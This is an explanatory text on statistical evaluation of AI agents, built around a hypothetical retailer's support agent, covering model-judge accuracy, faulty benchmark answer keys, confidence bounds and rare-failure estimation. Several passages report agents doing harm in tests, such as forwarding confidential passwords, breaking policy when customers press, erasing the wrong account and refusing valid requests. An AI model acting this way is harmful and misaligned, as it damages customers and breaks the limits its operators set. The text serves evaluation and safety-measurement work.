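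A grader's error rates may also differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to justify using the same calibration set for different models, and warns that a small remaining bias can reverse a close comparison. If the new version of the retailer's agent words its messages differently, the grader may miss more failures than it did with the old version.

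### How well model judges detect harmful actions

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, compared a model judge with people. In its 300 tasks, the user's instruction is harmless but carrying it out can do harm, for instance because a document the agent is asked to forward contains confidential passwords. For each task, experts wrote down which actions would count as harmful. GPT-4o used these notes to judge runs on 250 of the tasks. The other 50 involved pop-ups, and the position of the agent's click was enough to grade them.

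Human experts independently labelled all 250 tasks for two systems, an agent running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and a multi-agent system called CoAct-1. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.945 for the Claude agent and 0.864 for CoAct-1.

The scores are high, but this test was easier for the judge than the retailer's would be. The judge was told which harm to look for in each task, and harm was common, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet doing something harmful in at least one of three runs on 73% of the 300 tasks. Kappa also doesn't show how often the judge flags sound runs, which matters most when harm is rare.

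*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that remember earlier work, compares its judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a human annotator. When agents responded without their memory, the judge flagged 79 of the 83 responses that the annotator considered unsafe (a sensitivity of 95%) and 35 of the 772 that the annotator considered safe (a wrong-flag rate of 4.5%). About 69% of its flags were correct, because nearly one response in ten was unsafe. If serious failures occurred in 0.2% of trials and the error rates stayed the same, only 4% of the flags would be correct. The judge wrongly flagged more responses when identifying harm that the memory had caused. It caught all 81 cases but also flagged 80 of the other 774, so about half its flags were false.

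Other studies report only how often the judge and people agree, which is a poor measure when failures are rare. If 0.2% of trials fail, a grader that never flags anything agrees with perfect human labels 99.8% of the time. Agreement varies widely between studies. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people gave the same verdict on 97% of 216 runs, and DeepSeek-R1 matched them on 96% of the runs where they agreed. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people agreed on only 80% of 160 runs, and GPT-5.4 matched them on 85% of those. Newer judges still make mistakes. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manual safety verdict on 269 of 300 interactions.

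Human labels need checking too. The annotators in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) agreed in 88.4% of paired judgments on whether an agent had succeeded, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

### Errors in τ-bench's answer keys

The answer keys for τ-bench's 50 airline tasks list the expected database changes. Cuadron and colleagues compared these keys with the airline's written policy and corrected 24 of them. Some keys required actions that the policy forbids. In one task, the agent had to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking. Other keys required the agent to cancel a reservation before the customer had agreed, so a cautious agent failed these tasks while one that broke the rules could pass.

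In other tasks, the key accepted only one of several correct results. One key accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free ones. The researchers also found that 31 of the 50 instructions were too vague. In one, the customer asked to pay with "the credit card" but had two. The researchers estimate that the errors limited scores on the airline tasks to about 70%.

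They then tested three models on the original tasks and on a version with corrected keys and clearer instructions. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first, so the errors had affected the ranking as well as the scores. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the corrected keys from that of the clearer instructions. Some of the corrections are open to dispute. To match one new key, the agent has to cancel a booking because the customer says somebody approved the cancellation by phone, which a dishonest customer might also say.

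Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks before they learned of the earlier audit. Twenty of these were also among Cuadron's 24. Of the 25, nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the 25 faulty tasks, the share of tasks an agent could be expected to pass five times in a row, averaged across 13 models, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

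Measured against the manual audit, GPT-5 found 92% of the faulty tasks, but 34% of its flags were false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96% of the faulty tasks, and 27% of its flags were false alarms.

In their reliability study, Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 tasks that Cuadron's team had not faulted. Agents score differently on these tasks than on the full set of 50. The next table gives average scores for the 13 agents listed on both Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the 26 tasks and its page for all 50.

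| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Predictability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Safety | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Predictability measures whether an agent's confidence matches its results. It improved because wrong keys had made agents look overconfident when they solved a task and confidently said so. Consistency didn't improve, probably because impossible tasks don't lower it. An agent that fails a task in all five attempts counts as fully consistent in its outcomes. The 24 excluded tasks may also have been harder, which could explain part of the change in the other measures.

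Answer keys for an agent's messages can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which a customer cancelled two reservations and asked for the total cost of her other flights. The agent made the right changes and correctly answered $708, but it failed because the key required 1628, a total that included reservations she had asked to cancel.

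Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that better models failed relatively often. The retailer could do the same, but checking only failed runs can't reveal an answer key that accepts a harmful action. Someone also has to compare all 100 keys for refunds and deletions with the shop's policy. If wrong keys caused two of the new version's six failed deletions, correcting them would raise its pass rate on deletions from 80% to 86.7%.

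### What each way of grading can detect

| Method | Detects well | Misses or misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the final state | Wrong or missing changes to records | Unauthorized steps that leave no trace, and correct results that the key doesn't list |
| Checking the sequence of actions | Skipped checks and forbidden actions | Acceptable routes that the evaluator didn't foresee |
| Model as judge | False statements, and problems that nobody wrote a rule for | Anything missing from the record it receives |
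| Human review | Unusual cases and unclear policies | Large numbers of trials, because reading takes time |

A trial's final records can match the answer key even if the agent took an unauthorized step. The agent may do the right things in the wrong order, for example by deleting an account before asking the customer to confirm. It may undo its mistake, for example by cancelling a stranger's order and then restoring it. Or the step may change nothing in the database, for example if the agent reads a stranger's address.

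The evaluator therefore has to grade the steps as well. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) gives its model judge two separate questions: whether the agent stayed within its authority, and whether its actions were unsafe even if the user asked for them. The judge must count an unsafe attempt even if the agent or a control later limited the damage. An ordinary authorized action that fails does not count as unsafe.

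Requiring one exact sequence of actions is too strict. Cuadron and colleagues corrected several answer keys that had failed agents for making the right changes in a different order. It is better to check for specific rules, such as "no deletion before the customer confirms", and accept any sequence that obeys them.

A model judge can grade an agent's steps only if it sees them. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk that produces correct runs and then inserts one fault at a time, so the right label for each of the 400 runs is known. A fairly small judge model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply could not detect four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often, since its input was identical for both.

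Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the correct runs from the flag rate on their faulty copies. For faults that spoiled the final state, the judge flagged 84% of runs, 39 percentage points more than for the matching correct runs. For faults that left the final state intact, it flagged 45%, only 5 points more. The denominator of the correction formula, Se + Sp − 1, is a similar difference, the flag rate on failures minus the flag rate on sound trials. If a grader flags both equally often, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

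Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one particular behaviour in a finished log is much easier than doing the task. This is their answer to the objection that if a model reads the logs, someone has to evaluate that model, and perhaps its evaluator as well. In their own logs, they found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the policy when a simulated customer pressed for an exception, although the share of tasks each model passed five times in a row was about the same.

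### A procedure for checking the grades

After correcting the answer keys, the evaluator can check the grades in four steps:

1. **Review every flagged serious failure by hand.** Because people will remove the false alarms, the evaluator can set the grader to flag anything doubtful. For rare events such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues likewise advise concentrating on avoiding missed cases.
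2. **Review a random sample of unflagged trials in each high-consequence segment.** The retailer has only 100 trials of refunds and deletions, so its staff can read them all.
3. **Report the rates of missed failures and of wrong flags for each segment.** The counts behind each rate should appear beside it.
4. **Count correct refusals and handovers to a person separately from failures.** They also need a separate line from completed requests.

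Suppose a larger evaluation has 2,000 trials in one segment. The grader flags 50 for serious failures, and reviewers confirm 36. They then read 390 of the 1,950 unflagged trials and find one serious failure, which suggests about five among all the unflagged trials. That brings the estimated total to 41 failures and the grader's estimated sensitivity to 36/41, or 88%. The grader wrongly flagged 14 of about 1,959 trials without a serious failure, or 0.7%. But finding one missed failure in the sample is compatible with one to about 28 among all the unflagged trials, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 56%. If that is too uncertain for a release decision, the reviewers have to read more of the unflagged trials.

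The reviewers should not know which trials the grader flagged, so it helps to mix flagged and unflagged trials together. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had the same information as the judge, so their judgments could be compared fairly. The retailer's reviewers, however, need the full log and database records to find missed failures, because otherwise they could miss the same things as the grader.

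For the new version's 30 deletion tasks, the final count might look like this:

| Outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| Deleted the right account | 19 |
| Correctly refused an impostor | 3 |
| Correctly handed the request to staff | 2 |
| Refused a valid request | 4 |
| Erased the wrong account | 2 |

The first three rows make up the 24 passes. If the grader counted every refusal and handover as a failure, the pass rate would be 63% instead of 80%, and the agent would lose credit for turning away impostors. If it counted them all as passes, an agent that refused every request would score 100%.

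An agent may also do no harm in a trial because it lacks ability rather than because it is cautious. Ding and colleagues count only an explicit rejection of a risky request as a refusal. One model they tested, OpenCUA-72B, did slightly less harm than a smaller version on two kinds of task, which they attribute to hallucinations over several steps. *LPS-Bench* has a separate verdict for runs that failed to execute, but it still counts a run as unsafe if the agent did something unsafe before the failure.

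## How many tests each segment needs

Even if every grade is correct, 30 deletion tasks are a small sample. The new version passed 24 of them, but it might have passed 21 or 27 of another 30 tasks of the same kind. The fewer tests a segment has, the more its pass rate varies by chance, and high-consequence segments usually have the fewest tests.

### What a run without failures shows

Evaluators usually calculate this variation with the binomial model, which assumes that every trial fails with the same probability f and that one trial's result doesn't affect another's. The probability that all N trials pass is then (1 − f)^N. An agent that fails 5% of deletion requests has a 21% chance of passing 30 in a row, so passing all 30 is weak evidence against a 5% failure rate. For an agent that fails 9.5% of requests, the chance is 5%.

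The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. At 95% confidence, a rate counts as compatible if it would produce a result at least this good 5% of the time or more. For N trials without a failure, solving (1 − f)^N = 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

An agent that passes all 30 deletion tests could still mishandle as many as 9.5% of deletion requests.

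If a segment has no failures in N trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate f at roughly 3/N. This works because (1 − f)^N is close to e^(−fN) when f is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. The bound is about 10% after 30 trials without a failure, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/N.

The 95% means that if an evaluator calculated such bounds for many agents, at most 5% of the bounds would be lower than the agent's true failure rate. The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test. The retailer wrote some of its deletion tasks to fill gaps in the coverage table, so they aren't a random sample of what customers ask, and the agent may fail more or less often on real requests.

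### Choosing the size of a test

The same formula gives the number of trials needed to show that a failure rate is below a chosen limit. The table uses 95% confidence and also covers tests that allow one or two failures.

| Failures allowed | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

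The evaluator has to choose a row before the test, because extending a 299-trial test after its first failure gives a bad agent another chance to pass (the section on release decisions returns to this). Grading errors also raise the number of trials needed. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 332 trials with no flagged failures instead of 299. Ordinary tests become impractical for rates below about one in 1,000, and the next section describes other methods.

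A strict test also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. An agent would need a true failure rate of about one in 5,800 to pass that test 95% of the time. Larger tests that allow some failures reject fewer good agents. The 0.5% agent passes the 473-trial test 32% of the time and the 628-trial test 39% of the time. With about 1,940 trials and up to 12 failures allowed, it passes about 82% of the time, while an agent that fails 1% of the time still passes no more than 5% of the time.

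General guidance leaves the number of tests to the evaluator. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a network of ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, recommends balancing the number of test items and trials against the budget. It also suggests a power analysis, which calculates how likely a test is to detect a difference of a given size. It leaves detailed advice on agents to other publications. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes software that doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 items. Even 15 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 18%.

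### Intervals for each segment

A two-sided confidence interval has both a lower and an upper bound. The usual interval is the pass rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where one standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends standard errors of this kind for evaluations with many questions. In a small segment, they can give nonsensical intervals. For the old version's 29 passes in 30 deletion tasks, the interval would run from 90% to 103%. For 30 passes in 30, it would run from 100% to 100%, as if no uncertainty remained.

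Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against this method for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated test results for models whose true pass rates they knew, then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test results, also performed poorly. Arawjo advises against them for fewer than 100 items.

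Bowyer and her co-authors' finding does not affect Miller's advice for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but it does affect the retailer's 30 deletions. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2N ± z√(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96.

It never extends beyond 0% or 100%, and it does not shrink to zero width after a perfect score. The exact bound for zero failures comes from a different type of interval, called Clopper-Pearson. These intervals tend to be wider than necessary, which is acceptable for a safety limit.

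The next table gives Wilson intervals for the retailer's results. Its last column comes from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if both versions were equally good. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05.

| Segment | Old version | 95% interval | New version | 95% interval | p-value |
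|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information requests | 630 of 700 | 88% to 92% | 672 of 700 | 94% to 97% | below 0.001 |
| Reversible order changes | 170 of 200 | 79% to 89% | 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% | 0.17 |
| Refunds | 67 of 70 | 88% to 99% | 59 of 70 | 74% to 91% | 0.045 |
| Account deletions | 29 of 30 | 83% to 99% | 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% | 0.10 |
| All tasks | 896 of 1,000 | 88% to 91% | 935 of 1,000 | 92% to 95% | 0.002 |

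The new version's interval is 3 points wide for the aggregate and 28 points wide for deletions. A reader who required statistical significance for every result would accept the overall improvement and the decline on refunds but dismiss the decline on deletions, the largest in the table.

### Why a p-value of 0.10 does not make deletions safe

With 30 tasks per version, Fisher's test misses most real declines of this size. Suppose the true failure rate on deletions is one in 30 for the old version and six in 30 for the new one. If the retailer repeated the experiment many times with fresh tasks, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only about a third of the time. If 60 tasks per version produced the same pass rates, the p-value would be 0.008.

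Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) met the same problem in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, when they examined a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. They found no significant differences between groups of patients in how often the model missed a readmission. They concluded from the wide intervals that the samples were too small to show whether the groups differed, and warned against reading the result as evidence of equal performance.

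A Bayesian calculation makes the evidence about deletions easier to interpret. It starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each pass rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If every pass rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 97% probability that the new version fails more deletions than the old one, and only a 3% probability that the new version's true pass rate on deletions is above 90%. Both figures depend on the prior, and a retailer with good reason to expect the two versions to perform similarly would get less than 97%. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with treating "not significant" as "no change".

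In *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) imagine a safety threshold of 25% correct answers, above which a model's abilities become a concern. A score of 24.9% would count as harmless and 25.1% as risky, although the test is not precise enough to distinguish them. The researchers argue for basing decisions on probabilities instead.

The new version made a serious error in two of its 30 deletion trials, erasing the wrong account each time. The 95% upper bound for such errors is 19.5% of deletions, or about 20 accounts in every 100,000 customer requests. This bound does not depend on how well the old version performed.

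Comparing intervals by eye can also mislead. The two intervals for refunds overlap between 88% and 91%, yet the p-value is 0.045. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian intervals for repeated attempts, advises declaring a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. The fall in refunds would not count as a difference under that rule. The rule helps prevent false claims that one model beats another, but a retailer checking for a drop in performance needs a more sensitive test.

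### Comparing the versions task by task

Fisher's test assumes the two versions' results are independent, but both versions attempted the same tasks. A paired test uses only the tasks that one version passed and the other failed, since the rest don't show which version is better. It calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each difference were equally likely to favour either version.

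For deletions, the old version failed one task and the new version failed six. If the old version's failure is among those six, five tasks got worse and none improved, which gives a p-value of 0.06. If the new version passed that task and failed six others, the p-value is 0.125.

The possible p-values range more widely for refunds. The old version failed three tests and the new one failed 11. If the new version failed the same three plus eight more, the p-value is 0.008. If it fixed all three and failed 11 others, the p-value is 0.057. The same totals can therefore be strong or doubtful evidence, and readers can't tell which from the totals alone.

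Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise because hard tasks tend to be hard for both versions. If the two versions' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between them. Miller recommends pairing wherever practical. Pairing also gives the retailer a list of newly failed tasks to check for a common cause.

*AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 trials per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. This estimate fits a drop from 90% to 80% when the developer already knows the old rate. If both rates have to be measured on separate tasks, the usual formula gives about 210 trials per version. At the paper's upper price of $15 per run, running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $75,000.

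The paper therefore suggests sequential testing, in which the evaluator checks results as they arrive and stops when a preset rule shows enough evidence either way. In its own experiments, this cut the number of trials by 78%. The reduction will be smaller for an agent whose true rate is close to the limit, because those cases need the most trials to decide. The paper also uses a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few trials, and this is the right verdict on whether deletions got worse.

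### Repeated trials of one task

The binomial model behind the 299-trial test requires independent trials, so running the 30 deletion tasks ten times each would not satisfy it, even though that produces 300 trials. Ten attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. If the agent misunderstands one customer's message, it may well misunderstand it all ten times.

The correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how similar results within a task are. It is 0 if two trials of the same task are no more alike than trials of different tasks, and 1 if all trials of a task always end alike. With m trials per task, the variance of the overall pass rate is larger than for the same number of independent trials by a factor called the design effect:

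design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of trials by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With ten trials per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 300 trials are as informative as about 55 independent ones.

| Trials of each of 30 tasks | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 150 | 50 |
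| 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 59 |

Repeating these tasks cannot give the retailer the equivalent of more than 60 independent tests. If all 300 trials passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 5%, not the 1% that 300 independent tests would give. Miller calculates a similar limit for questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice removes a third of the variance in the average score, asking it six times removes five-ninths, and no number of repeats removes more than two-thirds.

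Different tasks can also be too similar. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small model on school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between random draws of 100 problems when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The retailer would have nearly the same problem if it created its deletion tasks by changing the names and dates in three model conversations.

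Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a correlation of about 0.04 in results from 129 AI systems. Even so, forty tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. The effect of grouping therefore has to be measured, and Qiu shows that it can be estimated from earlier results. Results from ten other systems predicted the effect for a typical new system to within 3% when the tasks came from at least two projects. The retailer could estimate the correlation from repeated trials of its old version. It will need an estimate from other data if the new version passes everything, because a test without failures can't show whether failures cluster.

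The usual correction for grouped questions is the clustered standard error, which accounts for similarity within groups. Miller found that it could be more than three times as large as the ordinary standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. The clustered error also needs many groups to be reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals on small sets contained the true rate less often than they should, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable.

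A simpler approach is to count tasks instead of trials. The evaluator marks a task as failed if any of its ten trials failed, then applies the binomial bound to the 30 tasks. If no task failed, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the agent would fail at least once in ten attempts on at most 9.5% of similar tasks.

Repeated trials give full information only about the tasks in the test. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which announces a publication on statistical methods, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Three hundred trials on the 30 deletion tasks measure benchmark accuracy quite precisely, but customers will send different requests, so the release decision depends on generalized accuracy.

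### Success in every attempt: pass^k

Repeated trials show whether an agent is consistent. Consistency is measured by pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. It is easily confused with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts.

If the agent passes a task with probability p, its pass^k on that task is p^k. To estimate it from n trials with c passes, the evaluator calculates the share of all possible selections of k trials that contain only passes:

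pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. After nine passes in ten trials, pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%.

Suppose two agents each pass 80% of their deletion trials. The first has an 80% chance of passing each trial on every task, so its pass^5 is 0.8^5, or 33%. The second always passes 24 of the 30 tasks and always fails the other six, so its pass^5 is 80%. The second agent is easier to make safe, because the retailer can identify the six kinds of request it fails and send them to staff.

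Pass^k is the right measure when the same job recurs and one failure spoils the whole series. If the agent pays a subscriber the same refund every month, pass^12 is the chance of a year without a mistake. Pass@k is more suitable when someone can check several attempts and keep the best, as with code that has to pass a set of tests. It would be a dangerous measure for deletions, because a correct second attempt doesn't restore an account that the first one erased.

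Neither measure replaces the ordinary pass rate for estimating how many requests will go wrong. Pass^k also doesn't give the chance of handling k different requests in a row. The agent that always fails six of the 30 tasks has a pass^5 of 80%, but it has only a 33% chance of correctly handling five deletion requests drawn at random from the same mix. Pass^k falls as k rises, so a figure can't be interpreted without its k. An agent that fails 0.5% of attempts on every task has a pass^10 of 95% and a pass^100 of 61%.

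### Borrowing information from other segments

Writing hundreds of distinct deletion tasks is expensive, so some segments may have few tests. The simplest choice is to compute a separate interval for each segment. This requires no assumptions about the other segments, but the intervals may be too wide to support any decision. Statisticians have developed alternatives that let the results in one segment influence the estimate for another, which they call borrowing strength.

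The structured regression method of Herlihy and colleagues is one of these. In the diabetes example, splitting a sample of 5,000 patients by race, age and gender gave 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten people. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts each group's result from its race, age and gender, medical information such as earlier hospital visits, and an adjustment specific to the group. A penalty discourages large adjustments. The method returns the separate estimates if there is no penalty and gives every group the same average if the penalty is very large. The researchers chose a penalty in between by checking which best predicted data held back from the fit.

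The estimates were much closer to the truth than estimates made separately for each group, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were also up to 20% narrower without becoming less reliable. An older Bayesian method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true values too often.

Hierarchical Bayesian models apply the same idea to several levels at once, such as trials within tasks and tasks within segments. Luettgau and colleagues recommend them for costly agent evaluations with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, and argue that analysing each group alone leads to overconfident claims about differences. NIST applied related statistical models to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and reports that these methods often gave narrower intervals than simpler ones but required more assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check. Arawjo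 is more cautious and notes that such models are hard to fit to small evaluations.

For a release decision, the objection to all these methods is that they gain accuracy on average by accepting bias in individual segments. Herlihy and colleagues say as much about their own. A formula from one of the simpler methods in their comparison, called empirical Bayes, shows how the bias arises:

new estimate = average + w × (segment's own rate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

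Here σ is the standard error of the segment's own rate, and τ (tau) is how much true rates typically differ between segments. The new version's success rate on deletions is 80%, with a σ of 7.3 points. With the aggregate rate of 93.5% as the average and a τ of 5 points, w is 0.32 and the new estimate is 89%. This lowers the apparent failure rate on deletions from 20% to 11%, entirely because the agent is good at other work. If τ is 10 points, the estimate is 85%.

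The retailer has only four segments from which to estimate that spread, so it can hardly tell from the data which figure is right. Deletions also use a different tool and different rules from questions about stock, so success on one is poor evidence of success on the other. Borrowing data makes more sense between groups of similar tasks, such as deletions requested in different languages. There it also protects against false alarms, because if a cell of 17 tasks has a few unlucky failures, its estimated failure rate moves closer to those of similar cells.

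In a high-consequence segment, a false alarm leads to more testing, while an overly favourable estimate can lead to erased accounts. It is therefore safer to base the decision on the segment's own interval and show the pooled estimate beside it, along with the assumed spread. If only the pooled estimate meets the retailer's limit, the segment needs more deletion tasks. With 300 of them and the same 80% pass rate, the formula would give 82% instead of 89%, because a large segment's estimate depends mostly on its own result.

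## Estimating failures too rare to meet in ordinary tests

A few hundred test tasks can reveal a failure that occurs once in a hundred requests, but grave failures can matter at much lower rates. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. At a retailer with 10,000 requests a day, a failure with the same rate per request would happen about once every 100 days.

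By the rule of three, it takes about three million trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. At $15 a run, the top of the price range *AgentAssay* gives, those trials would cost $45 million. Replaying logged conversations is cheaper, but OpenAI's version of this method can't reliably measure failures this rare.

### Why ordinary testing cannot establish extreme reliability

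Testing driverless cars raises the same problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates how far the cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

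Aircraft software has even stricter targets, such as one failure per billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and the rule of three requires three times that much testing without a failure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected the common workaround of combining several unreliable programs and multiplying their failure rates.

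Multiplying the failure rates of an agent and a second model that checks its work is reliable only if the two fail independently. Suppose the agent makes a grave mistake in one task per 1,000, and the checker misses one mistake in 1,000. If their failures are independent, a grave mistake gets through once in a million tasks. But if both models misread the same ambiguous messages, the checker might miss one in ten of the agent's mistakes, and the true rate would be one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without the testing that multiplying the rates was supposed to avoid.

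Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, showed that a test record without failures justifies only limited confidence in future performance. If an evaluator has no other evidence and considers every failure rate equally plausible beforehand, then after a million tasks without a failure, the chance that the next million will also be free of failures is only about 50%. Justifying more confidence requires other evidence, such as a proof that the agent cannot reach the deletion tool.

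### Testing under the dangerous condition

An evaluator who knows which dangerous condition makes a rare failure likely can skip most of the trials and test under that condition. The overall failure rate is the share of tasks in which the condition occurs, multiplied by the failure rate under that condition.

Suppose the retailer fixes the faults that led to wrong deletions, and the repaired version passes all 30 deletion tasks. One request in 10,000 is a deletion request from a customer with two accounts, and in 5% of these the agent still deletes the wrong one. The test set has only four such tasks, so the agent would pass all four 81% of the time despite the fault. The overall failure rate is 1/10,000 × 5%, or five in a million requests. To see three failures, the retailer would need about 600,000 trials with randomly chosen requests, but only about 60 with deletion requests from customers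 with two accounts.

With three failures in 60 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate under the condition is still wide, at 1.7% to 13.7%, or 1.7 to 13.7 failures per million requests overall. The retailer also has to know how often the condition occurs, and an error in that share changes the estimated overall rate by the same factor. If the true share is one in 2,000 requests instead of one in 10,000, the overall rate is 25 per million instead of five.

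The share is usually easier to measure than the failure rate, because the retailer can count two-account deletions in its logs without running the agent. If it finds ten in 100,000 requests, the 95% interval for the share is about 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000. Combining the low ends of both intervals gives 0.8 failures per million requests, and combining the high ends gives 25.

The same calculation can cover several conditions, provided that they don't overlap:

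| Condition | Share of requests | Failure rate under it | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, customer has two accounts | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5 |
| Deletion, one account, tool error partway | 1 in 5,000 | 2% | 4 |
| Everything else | 99.97% | No failures in 1,000 random trials | 0 to 3,000 |

The two listed conditions add up to nine failures per million. The estimate leaves out any condition that nobody listed, even a dangerous one. For example, if one request in 50,000 contains unlisted wording that confuses the agent, and half of those requests end in a wrong deletion, that adds ten failures per million. The last row shows how little the random trials can rule out. The retailer can therefore report nine per million as the estimated rate from known causes, but not as an upper limit on the total.

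The test condition must also resemble the real one. If every simulated tool error produces the same clear message, but the real database sometimes stops responding, the 2% may be far too low.

### Importance sampling

Testing more often under dangerous conditions and then correcting for the oversampling is a simple case of importance sampling. The evaluator draws test cases from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weights each case by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the test, as in the section on coverage. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials divided by the total number of trials.

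Take a simplified agent that sometimes reveals a customer's address. Routine requests never cause this, ambiguous ones cause it 10% of the time, and impostors succeed 50% of the time. The true rate is 0.09% × 10% + 0.01% × 50%, or 140 per million requests. The evaluator runs 1,000 trials:

| Kind of request | Real share | Share of tests | Weight | Trials | Failures | Failures × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
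| Routine | 99.9% | 20% | 4.995 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.09% | 40% | 0.00225 | 400 | 40 | 0.09 |
| Impostor | 0.01% | 40% | 0.00025 | 400 | 200 | 0.05 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1,000 | 240 | 0.14 |

Dividing 0.14 by 1,000 gives the correct 140 per million. A thousand randomly chosen requests would most likely have produced no failure at all.

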